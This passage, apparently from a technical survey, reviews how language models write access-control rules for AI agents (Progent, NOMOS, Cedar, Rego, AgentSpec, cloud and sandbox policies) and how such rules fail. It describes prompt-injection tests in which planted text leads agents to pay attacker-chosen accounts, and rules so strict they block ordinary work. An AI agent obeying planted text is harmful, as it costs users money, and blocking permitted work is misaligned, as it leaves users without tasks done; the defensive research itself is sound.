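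### When the request doesn't name the payee

Progent did worse in the banking test described earlier, which was run by a competing team, Yu and colleagues. Attacks succeeded 5.6% of the time against Progent and never against NOMOS, whose rules come from a written banking policy. Under attack, the agent completed 64.9% of the users' tasks with no defence, 52.1% with Progent and 67.4% with NOMOS.

This test used a smaller model to write Progent's policies than the original test did, which may explain some of the difference. But a better model wouldn't have solved the main problem, which is that the user's request didn't contain the payee's account number in any of the sixteen successful attacks. Twelve of these attacks involved the two bill-payment requests described earlier. The other four involved refunds, where the user asked the agent to "send them the difference" and the account number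 was in the transaction history.

In these cases, a generator that has only the request must either allow payment to any account, which lets an attacker supply one, or forbid the payment, which makes the task impossible. Reading the bill would give it an account number, but the attacker may have written the bill, so the number could be wrong.

NOMOS avoids this problem by having a model compile the policy document into rules once, before any task begins. Its payment rule lists the permitted sources of the account number (the user's own words and the transaction history) instead of requiring a specific number, so it works however the user phrases the request. Writing rules once is also cheap. Compiling the airline policy from tau2-bench with a leading commercial model took 40 model calls and cost $1.02, with no further model calls while the agent worked.

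But a fixed rule about sources can be very costly when the agent's job is to act on things it finds by reading. Yu and colleagues wrote similar policies for AgentDojo's other three suites and measured benign utility:

| Suite | No defence | NOMOS |
|---|---|---|
| Travel | 75.0% | 70.0% |
| Banking | 79.2% | 70.8% |
| Office workspace | 87.5% | 65.0% |
| Slack | 90.5% | 14.3% |

In Slack, users often ask the agent to open a link a colleague posted or to send a message to a channel it has to look up. The rules blocked most of these tasks, because links from colleagues and attackers both come from text the agent read.

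The 0.0% for banking also has limits. In 8 of 288 attack cases, the planted text led the agent to pay someone already in the transaction history. The rule allowed these payments and AgentDojo didn't count them as successful attacks, but the user still lost money. Yu and colleagues also wrote the banking policy themselves, so the result partly reflects how well their policy suited the test.

Using both methods makes sense for the office assistant. A standing policy can control where account numbers may come from, and a policy for each task can remove the tools that the task doesn't need. Progent supports standing rules and applies them first, and a task policy can't override a standing prohibition. Yu and colleagues tested the two methods only separately, so the drawbacks of combining them are unknown.

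### Code, a policy language or a fixed list

A model can write its rules as ordinary program code, which can express almost any condition. Yu and colleagues describe a system by Zwerdling and colleagues in which a model writes a guard program for each tool and revises it until it passes tests based on model-written examples of permitted and forbidden behaviour. But no program can work out what every possible piece of code will do, so checks on these rules are often only as good as the tests.

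A policy language can express less, but programs can analyse it more thoroughly. Progent's solver can compare two policies because their conditions use only a few simple operations. Shi and colleagues write the policies in JSON because this data format is so common in training data that models can produce valid policies without further training. Text patterns are a weak point even in a restricted language. Conseca uses them for its conditions, and Tsai and Bagdasarian suggest replacing them with simpler comparisons.

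The strictest option is to have the model choose from a fixed list. In NOMOS, people first write a set of conditions, such as "recipient unknown", and the code to evaluate each one. The model then only matches sentences in the policy document to conditions and tools. When Yu and colleagues let the model write more freely, it reversed some rules, so they blocked what the policy permitted. This stopped when the model could only complete the phrase "block when" with a condition from the list.

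A fixed list of conditions can't express a rule that its authors didn't anticipate. The list for banking had no condition about web addresses. When Yu and colleagues used the banking list to write rules for Slack, 18.1% of attacks succeeded.

A fixed list probably works best for a few high-risk actions like payments, where people know in advance which conditions matter. A policy language is more practical for the other tools.

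### Translating a medical policy into Cedar

*Autoformalization* shows how a long document can become Cedar rules. Its pipeline works as follows:

1. A program reads the tool definitions and builds a Cedar schema, which lists the actions and arguments that a rule may mention.
2. Gemini 3 Pro reads the schema, the agent's instructions, the tool definitions and the policy documents, and drafts the rules.
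3. Cedar's own software checks the draft for syntax errors, names that aren't in the schema, rules that conflict and rules that can never have an effect. If it finds errors, the generator gets up to three more attempts.
4. Gemini 2.5 Flash compares the draft with the original documents and scores it against a list of criteria. Its comments go back to the generator.
5. Once the draft passes, a separate program enforces the rules. If that program encounters an error, it blocks the action.

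The researchers tested the pipeline on MedAgentBench, a benchmark for agents that work with electronic medical records. The benchmark has no safety policy, so they used one from earlier work by Hong and colleagues. That policy has 88 rules, drafted by GPT-5.2 and expanded through a hazard analysis. Hong and colleagues had written enforcement code by hand for 23 of them.

The researchers then ran the Cedar rules over recorded agent sessions to see which ones the rules would have blocked. In many sessions the agent only looked things up, so the most informative figures are for sessions in which it tried to change a record:

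| Recorded sessions | Tried to change a record | Blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tasks, general web requests | 89 | 89 |
| Ordinary tasks, specific tools | 84 | 79 |
| Ordinary tasks, specific tools and hand-written rules | 86 | 85 |
| Adversarial tasks, all three versions | 99 | 99 |

The rules in *Autoformalization* block all 99 adversarial sessions, but they also block nearly every ordinary session that involves a change. The paper presents the high block rates as evidence that its rules cover more of the policy than the hand-written ones, but a single rule forbidding all changes would have scored 100% on every row.

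Some of the ordinary sessions may have broken the policy. The two rules that fired most often, 416 times each, require the agent to restate the patient's identity before making a change and to get confirmation. If nobody confirmed a change in the recording, the confirmation rule blocks it even if the change was medically correct. A live agent might have asked for confirmation after the refusal and then finished the task, but a recording can't show this.

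The researchers state that they evaluated coverage, not the agent's usefulness, so the results don't show whether a hospital could work with these rules. The rules also don't come entirely from the policy document, because the researchers had Claude Opus 4.7 add restrictions from the code of Hong and colleagues' tool server.

Cedar also doesn't remember an agent's earlier actions. If a rule depends on that history, such as a rule that requires an allergy check before a prescription, other software has to supply it. The researchers plan to add rules about the order of actions.

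### What products offer

Amazon Web Services (AWS) has released Strands Box, an open-source sandbox for agents that keeps a history of events. Help Net Security's *Strands Box* describes it as a developer preview for Macs with Apple chips. The agent's shell commands, Python code, tool calls and network traffic pass through four checkpoints, which share this history. The checkpoints' rules are written in Dogwood, a policy language from AWS, and Strands Box refuses any action it checks unless a rule permits it.

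Because the record is shared, a rule can block outgoing web requests after the agent has read a customer file, whether through a shell command or a Python script. Another example is a rule that limits payments to $100 a day. But if the user gives the agent direct access to a file through the sandbox's settings, the policy doesn't check reads of that file and they don't appear in the record.

Strands Box comes with a policy-writing skill to help coding agents draft Dogwood rules. Marc Brooker of AWS acknowledges that the rules can look hard to read and write, but says the leading coding agents already write them well. Help Net Security gives no test results to support this. If users find the rules hard to read, they will have trouble noticing when an agent has written a bad one. AWS plans to add a command that generates a starter policy.

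AWS also documents a way to write policies in natural language for Bedrock AgentCore, its service for running agents. *Autoformalization* lists that documentation among its references.

### A prompt for the Acme payment

In the following example, the generator must write one rule per tool. The example assumes that the company keeps a register of suppliers and their bank accounts, which gives the generator a trusted source for the account number.

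```
Write access rules for an office assistant that calls tools.
A program will enforce the rules exactly as you write them.

REQUEST (typed by the user):
  pay the Acme invoice that came by e-mail

TOOLS:
  [the six tool schemas and the reviewed risk table]

TRUSTED RECORDS:
  Supplier register: Acme Ltd, account ACME-001, limit 2000
  Folder for saved invoices: ~/invoices

For each tool, give:
  tool:    a name from TOOLS
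  effect:  allow, ask or forbid
  when:    conditions on arguments, using only ==, <=, in, under
  source:  where each value comes from

Forbid any tool that the request does not need.
Use "ask" instead of "allow" if the action cannot be undone.
Set a condition on every deciding argument. Take the value only
from REQUEST or TRUSTED RECORDS. If it is in neither, write
UNKNOWN. Do not guess or leave the argument open.
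```

For `pay_invoice`, the model should return this rule:

```
tool:    pay_invoice
effect:  ask
when:    account == "ACME-001" and amount <= 2000
source:  payee from REQUEST; account and limit from supplier register
```

If the assistant tries to pay Acme's registered account, the software shows the user the payment and asks them to confirm it. It refuses payments to any other account without asking the user, who might otherwise approve a forged invoice in a hurry. The user should also check the payment reference, because the rule doesn't restrict it and it could contain private data.

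If Acme isn't in the register, the rule should contain `account == UNKNOWN`. The software should then refuse to start the task until a person supplies the account number from a source other than the e-mail. The same missing information caused trouble in the banking tests, but here someone notices the gap before the assistant opens the invoice.

The register must be harder to change than the mailbox. If the assistant can edit it, or if staff update bank details whenever a supplier e-mails new ones, an attacker can change the register first. A transaction history has a similar weakness. Yu and colleagues warn that an attacker could become a known party by sending the user an unexpected payment.

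The rule also doesn't prevent the assistant from paying the same invoice twice, because each payment meets the conditions separately. The user might notice the second confirmation, but a limit of one payment per request would be safer. The software needs a record of earlier payments to enforce that limit.

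## How model-written rules go wrong

A policy generator can invent a setting, such as a tool argument that doesn't exist. It can also combine real settings into a rule that means something other than what its author wanted. As an illustration, suppose the office assistant should be able to read only the files in its invoice folder:

```
allow read_file when folder == "~/invoices"    invented argument
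allow read_file when path == "~/invoices*"     valid, but too broad
allow read_file when path == "~/invoices/*"    as intended
```

A parser with the tool's schema will reject the top line, because `read_file` has no argument called `folder`. It will accept the middle line, even though that line also matches a folder called `~/invoices-payroll`. No syntax check can find this mistake, because the line is valid code for a different policy from the one intended.

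A checking program won't catch invented settings unless it has a list of the real ones. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy note in *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) that a rule in Rego, the rule language of the open-source program Open Policy Agent, can refer to a made-up field such as `input.user.department`, pass the syntax check and fail only when it runs. Models that repair settings for Kubernetes, a system for running software in containers, may also break the structure Kubernetes requires, so *Kubernetes Misconfigurations in the Wild* (2026) runs their repairs through a schema-based correction program.

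### A test on 372 access statements

Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy, who work at Apple, measured how often a model turns a plain sentence into a working Rego rule. They used 372 sentences from an existing dataset, each of which names who may or may not do what to which resource. One method was a single prompt that asked for valid Rego, refusal by default and the original meaning. The other was a staged pipeline:

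1. A model decides whether the sentence states an access rule, replaces its pronouns and splits it if it contains several rules.
2. A model extracts the decision, subject, action, resource, condition and purpose.
3. A program compares these components with the organisation's list of valid names.
4. A model writes the rule from the components, using only names on the list.
5. Programs merge duplicate rules, compile the code and lint it, which means checking it for poor style and likely mistakes. They also search the original sentence for words about ownership ("their own records") or status ("pending") and look for a matching condition in the rule. The model gets up to three attempts to fix any errors.
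6. The system generates tests and runs them.

Both methods used the same Claude model. The researchers counted a rule as correct if it compiled, passed the linter, allowed a request it should allow (the positive test), and refused one it should refuse (the negative test).

| Result | Direct prompt | Staged pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Statements for which it attempted a rule | 77 of 372 | 206 of 372 |
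| Correct, out of all 372 | 15.3% | 50.3% |
| Correct, out of the 77 that both attempted | 74.0% | 90.9% |

Most of the difference between 15.3% and 50.3% comes from missing rules rather than wrong ones. The direct prompt produced no code for 295 statements, and the researchers counted each as a failure. An engineer would normally ask again, so simple prompting can probably achieve more than 15.3%. The pipeline rejected 166 statements because it couldn't identify a subject, action or resource, although the dataset's labels supply all three.

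The tests also can't show that a "correct" rule fully matches the intended policy. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy say they measured operational validity, not full equivalence to that policy. The pipeline builds its tests from the same extracted components as the rule, so if the extraction step loses a condition, the tests won't check for it either.

The pipeline also adjusts the tests to fit the rule. If the rule requires something that the positive test lacks, a program adds it to the test, which lets an overly strict rule pass. If the rule would allow the request in the negative test, a program changes the request until the rule blocks it. This step is meant to fix badly built tests, but it can also hide a rule that is too loose. The researchers plan to separate test generation from rule generation.

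### Four faulty rules and their repairs

Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy describe four errors that the compiler doesn't report. The examples below use the office assistant and assume that the enforcement point runs a call only if the policy allows it and no deny rule matches.

**A missing deny rule.** The instruction is "The assistant must never delete files".

```
# faulty
default allow := false

# repaired
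default allow := false
deny if input.tool == "delete_file"
```

On its own, the faulty version stops deletions because it refuses every call. But if somebody adds a rule that allows all file tools, the assistant can delete files, because no active deny rule overrides the new permission.

**A dropped condition.** The instruction is "The assistant may pay invoices that a manager has approved".

```
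# faulty
allow if input.tool == "pay_invoice"

# repaired
allow if {
    input.tool == "pay_invoice"
    input.invoice.status == "approved"
}
```

The faulty rule lets the assistant pay any invoice. Testing it with an approved invoice won't reveal the error, because the correct rule also allows that payment.

**A named person widened to a role.** The instruction is "The assistant may e-mail the accountant assigned to the supplier".

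```
# faulty
allow if {
    input.tool == "send_mail"
    input.recipient.role == "accountant"
}

# repaired
allow if {
    input.tool == "send_mail"
    input.recipient.id == input.supplier.accountant_id
}
```

The faulty rule lets every accountant receive the mail. In the study's own example, a rule about "the assigned nurse" gives access to all nurses.

**No default refusal.** The instruction is "The assistant may search mail".

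```
# faulty
allow if input.tool == "search_mail"

# repaired
default allow := false
allow if input.tool == "search_mail"
```

When the assistant tries to pay an invoice, the faulty policy returns no result instead of "false". If the enforcement point blocks a call only when the policy returns "false", the payment goes through.

The researchers measured several of these properties on the 77 statements that both methods attempted:

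| Property | Direct prompt | Staged pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Active deny rule where the statement forbids something | 3 of 8 (37.5%) | 7 of 8 (87.5%) |
| Ownership condition where the statement has one | 2 of 5 (40%) | 5 of 5 (100%) |
| Status condition where the statement has one | 5 of 9 (55.6%) | 9 of 9 (100%) |
| Correct default | 100% | 97.4% |

These samples are so small that a single rule changes the rate for deny rules by 12.5 percentage points. The perfect scores for ownership and status are also less impressive than they look, because the pipeline searches specifically for those two conditions but not for others, such as "during business hours".

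The last row is more encouraging for people who use a single prompt. The prompt explicitly asked for refusal by default, and the model included it every time. Neither method invented a field in these 77 cases, so the errors that mattered were in what the rules meant.

### From one rule to ten

A success rate for single rules can give a misleading impression of a whole policy. If each rule has a 50.3% chance of being correct, the chance that ten independent rules are all correct is

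0.503¹⁰ ≈ 0.001, or about 0.1%.

The 50.3% includes statements for which the pipeline wrote nothing, and a person can easily notice a missing rule. The 90.9% rate is a better guide when the generator has returned all ten rules, but even then the chance that all ten are correct is about 39%. For a 95% chance that all ten are correct, each rule would need to be right about 99.5% of the time.

The calculation assumes that an error in one rule doesn't affect the chance of an error in another. This is probably false for rules that one model writes from one document. If the model applies the wrong meaning of "approved", it may get every rule about approval wrong. When errors cluster like this, more policies are entirely correct than the calculation implies, but the rest contain more errors each. If all ten rules were always right or wrong together, the chance of a fully correct policy would be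 50.3%.

### Hazards that the rules don't recognise

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, tested model-written rules on a different kind of agent, one that controls a household robot arm. Their rules have a trigger, a check and an enforcement action. One of their examples applies to money transfers:

```
rule @inspect_transfer
trigger Transfer
check   !is_to_family_member
enforce user_inspection
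end
```

Before a transfer, the software runs the check, a short Python function that returns true or false. If the recipient isn't a family member, the software asks the user to confirm. Other enforcement actions stop the agent, run a prescribed action instead, or have the model reconsider. The software hooks into the agent's loop, so it can run checks before an action, after the result arrives, and when the agent finishes.

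Either a person or a model can write the rules and their checks. For the robot, the researchers summarised the dangers in ten guidelines, such as not placing objects that can't be heated on a stove. OpenAI's o1 model then turned the guidelines into rules, with 25 of the benchmark's 250 risky tasks as examples. The researchers used the other 225 tasks for testing and reported a precision of 95.56% and a recall of 70.96%. The standard definitions are:

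precision = dangerous actions stopped ÷ all actions stopped

recall = dangerous actions stopped ÷ all dangerous actions

Recall matters more than precision for safety here because AgentSpec lets an action through unless a rule catches it. A recall of 70.96% means that about 29 of every 100 dangerous actions go ahead. High precision doesn't prevent these misses, because precision only measures how many of the stopped actions were dangerous.

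However, the paper may have swapped the labels for precision and recall. It also gives 95.56% as the share of risky tasks that the rules stopped, which is the definition of recall. The arithmetic supports this reading, because 215 out of 225 tasks is 95.56%, while no whole number of tasks out of 225 gives 70.96%. If the labels are swapped, the rules missed about 4% of the risky tasks, but about 29% of the actions they stopped were harmless. The miss rate in this experiment is therefore uncertain, between about 4% and 29%.

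The model-written rule about misplacing lighted candles didn't check whether the robot was picking up a lighted candle. Another rule didn't classify a kettle of wine as unsafe to heat. Given a guideline about pouring liquids, the model banned all pouring, so the robot couldn't water a houseplant. The researchers' own version allowed pouring onto a list of suitable objects, and that one rule prevented 96 risky scenarios. With a full set of hand-written rules, the robot carried out none of the hazardous tasks, and its success on safe tasks fell only from 58.62% to 54.26%.

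Wang and colleagues found similar problems in rules for code-running agents and self-driving cars. For the code-running agent, o1's rules caught 87.26% of risky programs, but some rules protected only the files that appeared in the examples, not similar system files. For self-driving cars, the rules prevented violations in five of eight scenarios. One rule for fog and rain limited the car's speed only in the fast lane. Newer models may make fewer of these mistakes, but the tendency to copy the examples too literally is a good reason to test rules on cases that weren't among the examples.

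### Cloud permissions

A cloud permissions policy written by a language model can have valid syntax and still make wrong decisions. In *Synthesizing Access Control Policies using Large Language Models*, Vatsa, Patel and Eiers (2025) had GPT-4 write a policy for each of 100 lists of requests to allow or refuse. All 100 policies were syntactically correct, but on average they decided only 83.82% of the requests correctly, even though the right answers were in the prompt.

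The researchers also had an engineer write loose descriptions of 47 existing policies. In most cases, the policy GPT-4 wrote from the description allowed some requests that the original refused and refused others that the original allowed. More structured descriptions, such as `ALLOW user:alice READ bucket:public-bucket/`, produced more precise policies in most cases.

*Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (Vatsa, Hall and Eiers, 2025) found related problems in reasoning models newer than GPT-4. In the study, models explained 587 AWS policies in words and then tried to rebuild each policy from the explanation alone. The best model, Grok 3, rebuilt an equivalent policy 93.7% of the time, while models without reasoning did so 15.4–45.8% of the time.

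Predicting what a policy would do was harder. When the researchers showed the reasoning models a policy and 20 sample requests, the models correctly predicted 59.1–67.9% of the decisions. The policy should allow half of the requests, so guessing would have scored about 50%. This suggests that a model can reproduce the form of a policy without working out its effects, and that a model's claim that a rule does what the user asked is weak evidence that it does.

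The researchers also argue that if an administrator has a complete and unambiguous specification, existing tools can compile it without a language model, but if the specification is ambiguous, there is nothing definite to check the model's policy against. This seems too pessimistic about ordinary use, because people can often recognise a mistake in a draft without having specified everything beforehand. But a better model still can't fully solve the problem, because some of the missing information is in the administrator's head.

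Models also make insecure choices when they write larger cloud configurations. Vargas, Mansilha and Kreutz (2026), in *Security-First Evaluation of Text-to-Terraform*, tested seven models on 17 tasks in Terraform, a language for describing cloud infrastructure. They ran two security scanners, Checkov and Trivy, on the valid configurations. The scanner results in this table come from prompts that named the required security checks and settings:

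| Model | Valid configurations, all prompts | Passed Checkov | Passed Trivy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 80.4% | 23.1% | 92.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.6% | 1.9% | 79.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 85.3% | 1.4% | 16.4% |
| WizardCoder-33B | 77.8% | 0.0% | 0.8% |

GPT-5.4 wrote the most valid configurations but did far worse on security than Claude Opus 4. Without security instructions, none of the three commercial models wrote a configuration that passed Checkov. A failure doesn't necessarily mean that an attacker can get in, because a configuration fails if it misses a single check, and some checks cover matters such as logging.

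People write insecure configurations too, so these rates should be compared with human ones. Shaw (2026), in *Compared to What?*, ran three scanners on 634 human-written templates and 1,196 model-written ones. Among files with similar numbers of resources, the models' files had 3.21–3.87 times as many security findings per resource, depending on the model and its settings. The ratio was highest for files with one resource, at 4.9, and fell to 1.4 for files with twenty or more, where the difference was not statistically significant.

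One weakness of the comparison is that 52 of the 100 prompts asked for something insecure, such as an open remote-access port, so models got extra findings for following instructions. When Shaw removed these prompts, every model's rate was still at least 2.4 times the human rate. The human templates came from three public collections of production-style and reference configurations, which may be tidier than everyday work.

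### Sandbox profiles

There is less evidence on sandbox profiles. In *Playing in the Sandbox*, Alhindi and Hallett (2025) watched seven experienced developers restrict a small monitoring program with seccomp, a Linux feature that limits which system calls (requests to the operating system's kernel) a program may make. One developer recorded the program's system calls, pasted the recording into ChatGPT and asked for a filter.

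ChatGPT's first filter listed the recorded calls as allowed but also allowed everything else by default. The developer soon noticed and changed the default. The program then crashed after a few cycles, because it renames its log file when the file reaches a certain size, and the recording had ended before that happened. The developer fixed this after a hint from the researchers. He had chosen ChatGPT to save time but took longer than anyone else who finished with a working sandbox.

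His final filter was also too loose because it allowed calls that the program needs only while starting up. One of them starts new programs, which would be useful to an attacker. Another developer, who wrote his filter by hand from the same kind of recording, made the same mistake. Together their filters allowed 15 unnecessary system calls. The recording contributed to these errors as much as the model did, because it omitted a call that the program needed later and included calls that it no longer needed.

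This problem also limits systems that generate rules from logs. *KubeGuard* (2025) uses models to write restrictive Kubernetes settings from the software's logs, and got its best results with GPT-4o. *BEACON* (2025) runs containers in emulated environments and derives seccomp filters from their behaviour. Varying the environment can reveal more of what a program does, but no set of runs is sure to include a rare event that needs an extra permission.

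### Deriving permissions from code

Another way to find the permissions a program needs is to analyse its source code. AWS's *IAM Policy Autopilot* does this for cloud permissions. It derives a starting policy by deterministic analysis, so a language model doesn't choose the permissions. AWS's *IAM Policy Autopilot now supports Terraform plan files* (2026) extends the method to the permissions needed to deploy infrastructure.

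The result still needs review. AWS warns that the analysis may include services that the application doesn't use. The analysis is deterministic, but a coding assistant that requests the policy through MCP may change the policy while adding it to a project.

Code analysis can also find excess permissions in existing policies. PrivLess, the system in *Permissions on the Loose* (2026), works out which cloud services an application's code calls and compares the permissions those calls need with the ones its developers granted.

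For the office assistant, this kind of analysis could show which cloud permissions the program behind `pay_invoice` needs to reach the payment service. As with OAuth scopes, the account and the amount would still need separate rules.

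## Checks a program can make before a rule is accepted

Many errors that models make in security rules follow patterns that a program can detect before anyone installs the policy. The fastest checks take milliseconds and need little more than the rule and the tool schemas. The strongest can show that the policy will never allow a certain kind of call, but someone must first define that kind of call in formal logic.

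| Check | What it needs | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed vocabulary | A list of permitted conditions | Invented conditions | A real condition in the wrong place |
| Majority vote | Several drafts | Errors in a minority of drafts | Errors that the model repeats |
| Structural checks | Tool schemas and two small tables | Rules that cannot work | Rules that work but have the wrong meaning |
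| Replay | Recorded sessions | Rules that refuse ordinary work | Situations missing from the recordings |
| Solver | An invariant in logic | Any allowed call that breaks the invariant | Anything the invariant leaves out |
| Proof about the checking program | A formal definition of the rule language | Bugs in how the program applies rules | A wrong policy |

NOMOS, the system that Yu and colleagues built to compile written policies into rules, uses everything in this table down to replay.

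### A fixed vocabulary and a vote

Each NOMOS rule has an identifier, a type, a list of tools, a condition and the policy sentence it came from. For example, the airline's sentence "Basic economy flights cannot be modified" becomes a rule that blocks `update_reservation_flights` when the condition `cabin_is_basic_economy` is true. The model chooses from a fixed list of 34 conditions for the three companies in tau2-bench, and the compiler rejects a rule with any other condition.

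The choice of condition also determines the rule's type. A "forbidden" rule blocks a call while its condition is true, and a "precondition" rule blocks a call until its condition becomes true. If information is missing, such as a record of whether the user confirmed a payment, a precondition blocks the call but a forbidden rule lets it through. NOMOS therefore favours preconditions for rules about confirmation and authorisation.

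A model's output can vary even at its most predictable setting, so NOMOS has the model draft the rules five times. It keeps a combination of type, condition and tool only if it appears in a majority of the drafts. This vote removed three candidate rules for the airline and one for the shop, but it can't remove a mistake that the model makes in most of the drafts.

### Checking whether a rule can work

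Before the vote, a short algorithm called RESOLVE examines every candidate. It doesn't use a language model or look at the policy text again. Besides the rule and the tool schemas, it needs two tables that people prepare in advance:

- Enable[*π*] lists the tools that can lift a block based on condition *π*.
- Reads[*π*] lists the arguments that condition *π* examines.

Let *S* be the agent's tools, *W* the tools that change something, and *P*ₜ the argument names of tool *t*. The algorithm then works as follows:

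1. If the rule's condition isn't in the vocabulary, reject the rule.
2. Look up the rule's type and its condition *π* in the vocabulary.
3. If Enable[*π*] has entries but Enable[*π*] ∩ *S* = ∅, reject the rule. Only tools that this agent lacks could lift the block.
4. Set *T* to the rule's tools ∩ *S*, which removes tools that don't exist. A rule for "all tools" survives only if its condition is a general one.
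5. If *π* is about confirmation, set *T* = *T* ∩ *W*, so that the user doesn't have to confirm lookups.
6. Remove from *T* any tool *t* for which Reads[*π*] has entries but Reads[*π*] ∩ *P*ₜ = ∅. The condition examines an argument that this tool doesn't have.
7. Set *T* = *T* \ Enable[*π*], so that the rule doesn't block the tools that can lift it.
8. If *T* is empty, reject the rule.
9. Otherwise, send the rule to the vote with its type, its condition and the tools in *T*.

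A rule the model drafted for the shop shows why step 7 matters. The shop's policy requires the agent to authenticate each customer at the start of the conversation by finding their user ID from an e-mail address or from a name and zip code. The model's rule blocked every tool until the agent had authenticated the customer. That included `find_user_id_by_name_zip` and `find_user_id_by_email`, which are the agent's only means of authenticating anyone, so the agent could never have used any tool.

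The draft passes the first six steps because its condition is in the vocabulary and both authentication tools exist. At step 7 the program finds the two tools in the Enable table and removes them from the rule. The repaired rule blocks ten other tools, such as `cancel_pending_order`, until the customer has authenticated. When Yu and colleagues turned off step 7 and left the vote on, the vote did not catch the error, and the faulty rule went into the final policy.

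Across its five drafts, the model produced 79 candidate rules for the airline and 53 for the shop. RESOLVE found structural faults in 29 of the airline's (37%) and 7 of the shop's (13%):

| Fault | Airline | Shop |
|---|---|---|
| Rule blocks the tools that could lift it | 0 | 4 |
| Rule demands confirmation for a lookup | 5 | 0 |
| Condition examines an argument the tool lacks | 8 | 1 |
| No available tool can lift the block | 5 | 0 |
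| Rule covers "all tools" without good reason | 11 | 2 |
| Rule names only invented tools | 0 | 0 |

After these repairs, rejections, the vote and the merging of duplicates, 10 airline rules and 5 shop rules remained. The last row of the table shows that the most obvious test, checking for invented names, would have found nothing here.

The model that drafted these rules, Gemma 4 26B, is fairly small, but a leading commercial model made some of the same mistakes. RESOLVE rejected 6 of the commercial model's 91 candidate rules for the airline because their conditions checked an argument that the tool doesn't take. Five of the six applied a condition about insurance to the tool for changing baggage. The commercial model also wrote a rule that would have refused every call, because it required authentication before any of the airline's 14 tools and the airline has no tool for authenticating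 customers. The compiler accepted this rule, but NOMOS repeats most of the compiler's checks whenever it loads a rule file, and this second round removed it.

Yu and colleagues compiled another set of candidate rules with all the checks turned off. Eight of the 14 airline rules and three of the five shop rules couldn't work.

A mismatch between a condition and a tool's arguments can also make a rule too loose. On AgentDojo, one NOMOS condition checked for unknown recipients using an argument called `recipient`. The mail tool in two of the suites calls this argument `recipients`, and Slack's channel tools have neither argument. Rules with this condition loaded normally but never refused a call to these tools. Fifteen of 105 attacks on Slack succeeded, all through a rule of this kind.

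The compiler can detect the mismatch and substitute a broader condition that checks any argument identifying a target. This stopped all fifteen attacks, but it also reduced benign utility on Slack from 57.1% to 14.3%, because the faulty rules had been letting through legitimate work along with the attacks.

RESOLVE checks for deadlock one rule at a time, so it can miss a deadlock between two rules. Suppose one rule blocks `read_file` until the assistant has used `search_mail`, and another blocks `search_mail` until it has used `read_file`. Each rule passes because it doesn't block the tool that lifts it, but together they stop the assistant from ever using either tool. Yu and colleagues built a two-rule file with this fault and found that NOMOS loaded it without reporting a problem. A program could check the whole file for such loops, but theirs doesn't.

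Structural checks also don't test what a rule means. The basic economy rule passed all of them, but it refused even the cabin upgrades that the airline's policy allows on these tickets when customers keep the same flights. Yu and colleagues found four wrongful refusals of this kind in a sample of recorded calls. Their hand-written reference rules contained the same mistake, so comparing the two sets of rules didn't reveal it.

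### Replaying old sessions

Replay means running a policy over recorded agent sessions to see what it would have refused. NOMOS replays sessions in which an agent worked without any rules, and looks only at those in which the agent completed its task. For each rule and each tool it covers, NOMOS calculates:

refusal rate = calls to the tool that the rule would refuse ÷ all calls to the tool

If the rate is 90% or more, NOMOS flags that combination of rule and tool for repair.

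The method caught one serious error, in rules for the telephone company. Under the policy, agents must "always check that the bill is overdue before sending a payment request". The model reversed this and wrote a rule that blocked payment requests while a bill was overdue, which is the only time the agent should send one. The rule used a real condition and a real tool, so it passed every structural check. In the replay, the rule blocked 47 of 49 legitimate payment requests.

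The same rule covered `resume_line`, the tool for reactivating a phone line, and refused none of the 44 calls to it, so the right repair was to remove one tool from the rule and keep the rest. An inverted rule for the office assistant might block `pay_invoice` while an invoice is unpaid. Replaying a month of ordinary payments would reveal the mistake immediately.

However, the evidence for replay is thin. The telephone rule comes from development work, and Yu and colleagues set the threshold at 90% instead of 100% partly because this rule let two requests through. No rule for the airline or the shop reached the threshold. The closest was the airline's confirmation rule, which refused 5 of 6 flight bookings. Most refusals by the confirmation rules happened because the recorded agent made several changes after a single "yes", while the rules require a new confirmation for each one. As with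 the MedAgentBench recordings, a replay can't show whether a live agent would have asked again.

Replay also can't test rules for a tool that the recordings don't include, such as the airline's `send_certificate` tool, which the agent never called in a successful session. Because NOMOS checks for refusals of legitimate calls, it finds only rules that are too strict. Finding rules that are too loose would also require recordings of calls that the policy ought to refuse.

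### Results with the compiled rules

Yu and colleagues measured how often an agent broke policy when it changed something, such as a booking or an order. They checked for violations using separate hand-written rules, 16 for the airline and 11 for the shop, to avoid judging the compiled rules by their own standard.

| Company | Violations without rules | Violations with NOMOS |
|---|---|---|
| Airline | 234 of 353 calls (66.3%) | 3 of 116 calls (2.6%) |
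| Shop | 188 of 611 calls (30.8%) | 40 of 582 calls (6.9%) |

Under a more lenient reading of the confirmation requirement, the rate fell from 36.8% to 2.6% for the airline and from 13.6% to 5.3% for the shop.

The airline agent made only a third as many changes under NOMOS, which may partly explain why it was safer, but it also completed the task without breaking a rule in more conversations (47.6%, up from 32.4%). In the shop, this share rose from 41.0% to 47.8% on the strict reading of the confirmation requirement but hardly changed on the lenient one.

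Twenty-one of the shop's 40 remaining violations happened because the compiler had never turned two of the policy's requirements into rules. One requirement covers where refunds may go, and the other covers exchanging an item for itself. The compiler found rules in only 8 of the 12 sections of the shop's policy and 6 of the 8 sections of the airline's. None of the compiler's checks reports a requirement that the model left out.

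These results come from a preprint by employees of Corners, the company that developed NOMOS. Corners has published the rules NOMOS produced, the policies the company wrote and the hand-written rules it used for measurement, but not the compiler or the program that enforces the rules. Other researchers can therefore inspect what NOMOS produced but can't run NOMOS on a new policy.

### Asking a solver for a counterexample

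An invariant is a statement that must hold under every version of the policy. For the office assistant, one might be that it never pays an unapproved account. An SMT solver, the kind of program Progent uses to compare an old policy with a new one, can check this for every possible payment at once, while a tester could try a few hundred.

In this illustration, the approved accounts are ACME-001 and BOLT-002, and the model has drafted two rules:

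```
allow pay_invoice when account == "ACME-001" and amount <= 2000
allow pay_invoice when amount <= 50
```

To check the invariant, a program asks the solver whether any request exists that the policy allows and whose payee is not approved. In logic, it asks whether there is an account *a* and an amount *m* such that:

[(*a* = ACME-001 ∧ *m* ≤ 2000) ∨ *m* ≤ 50] ∧ *a* ≠ ACME-001 ∧ *a* ≠ BOLT-002

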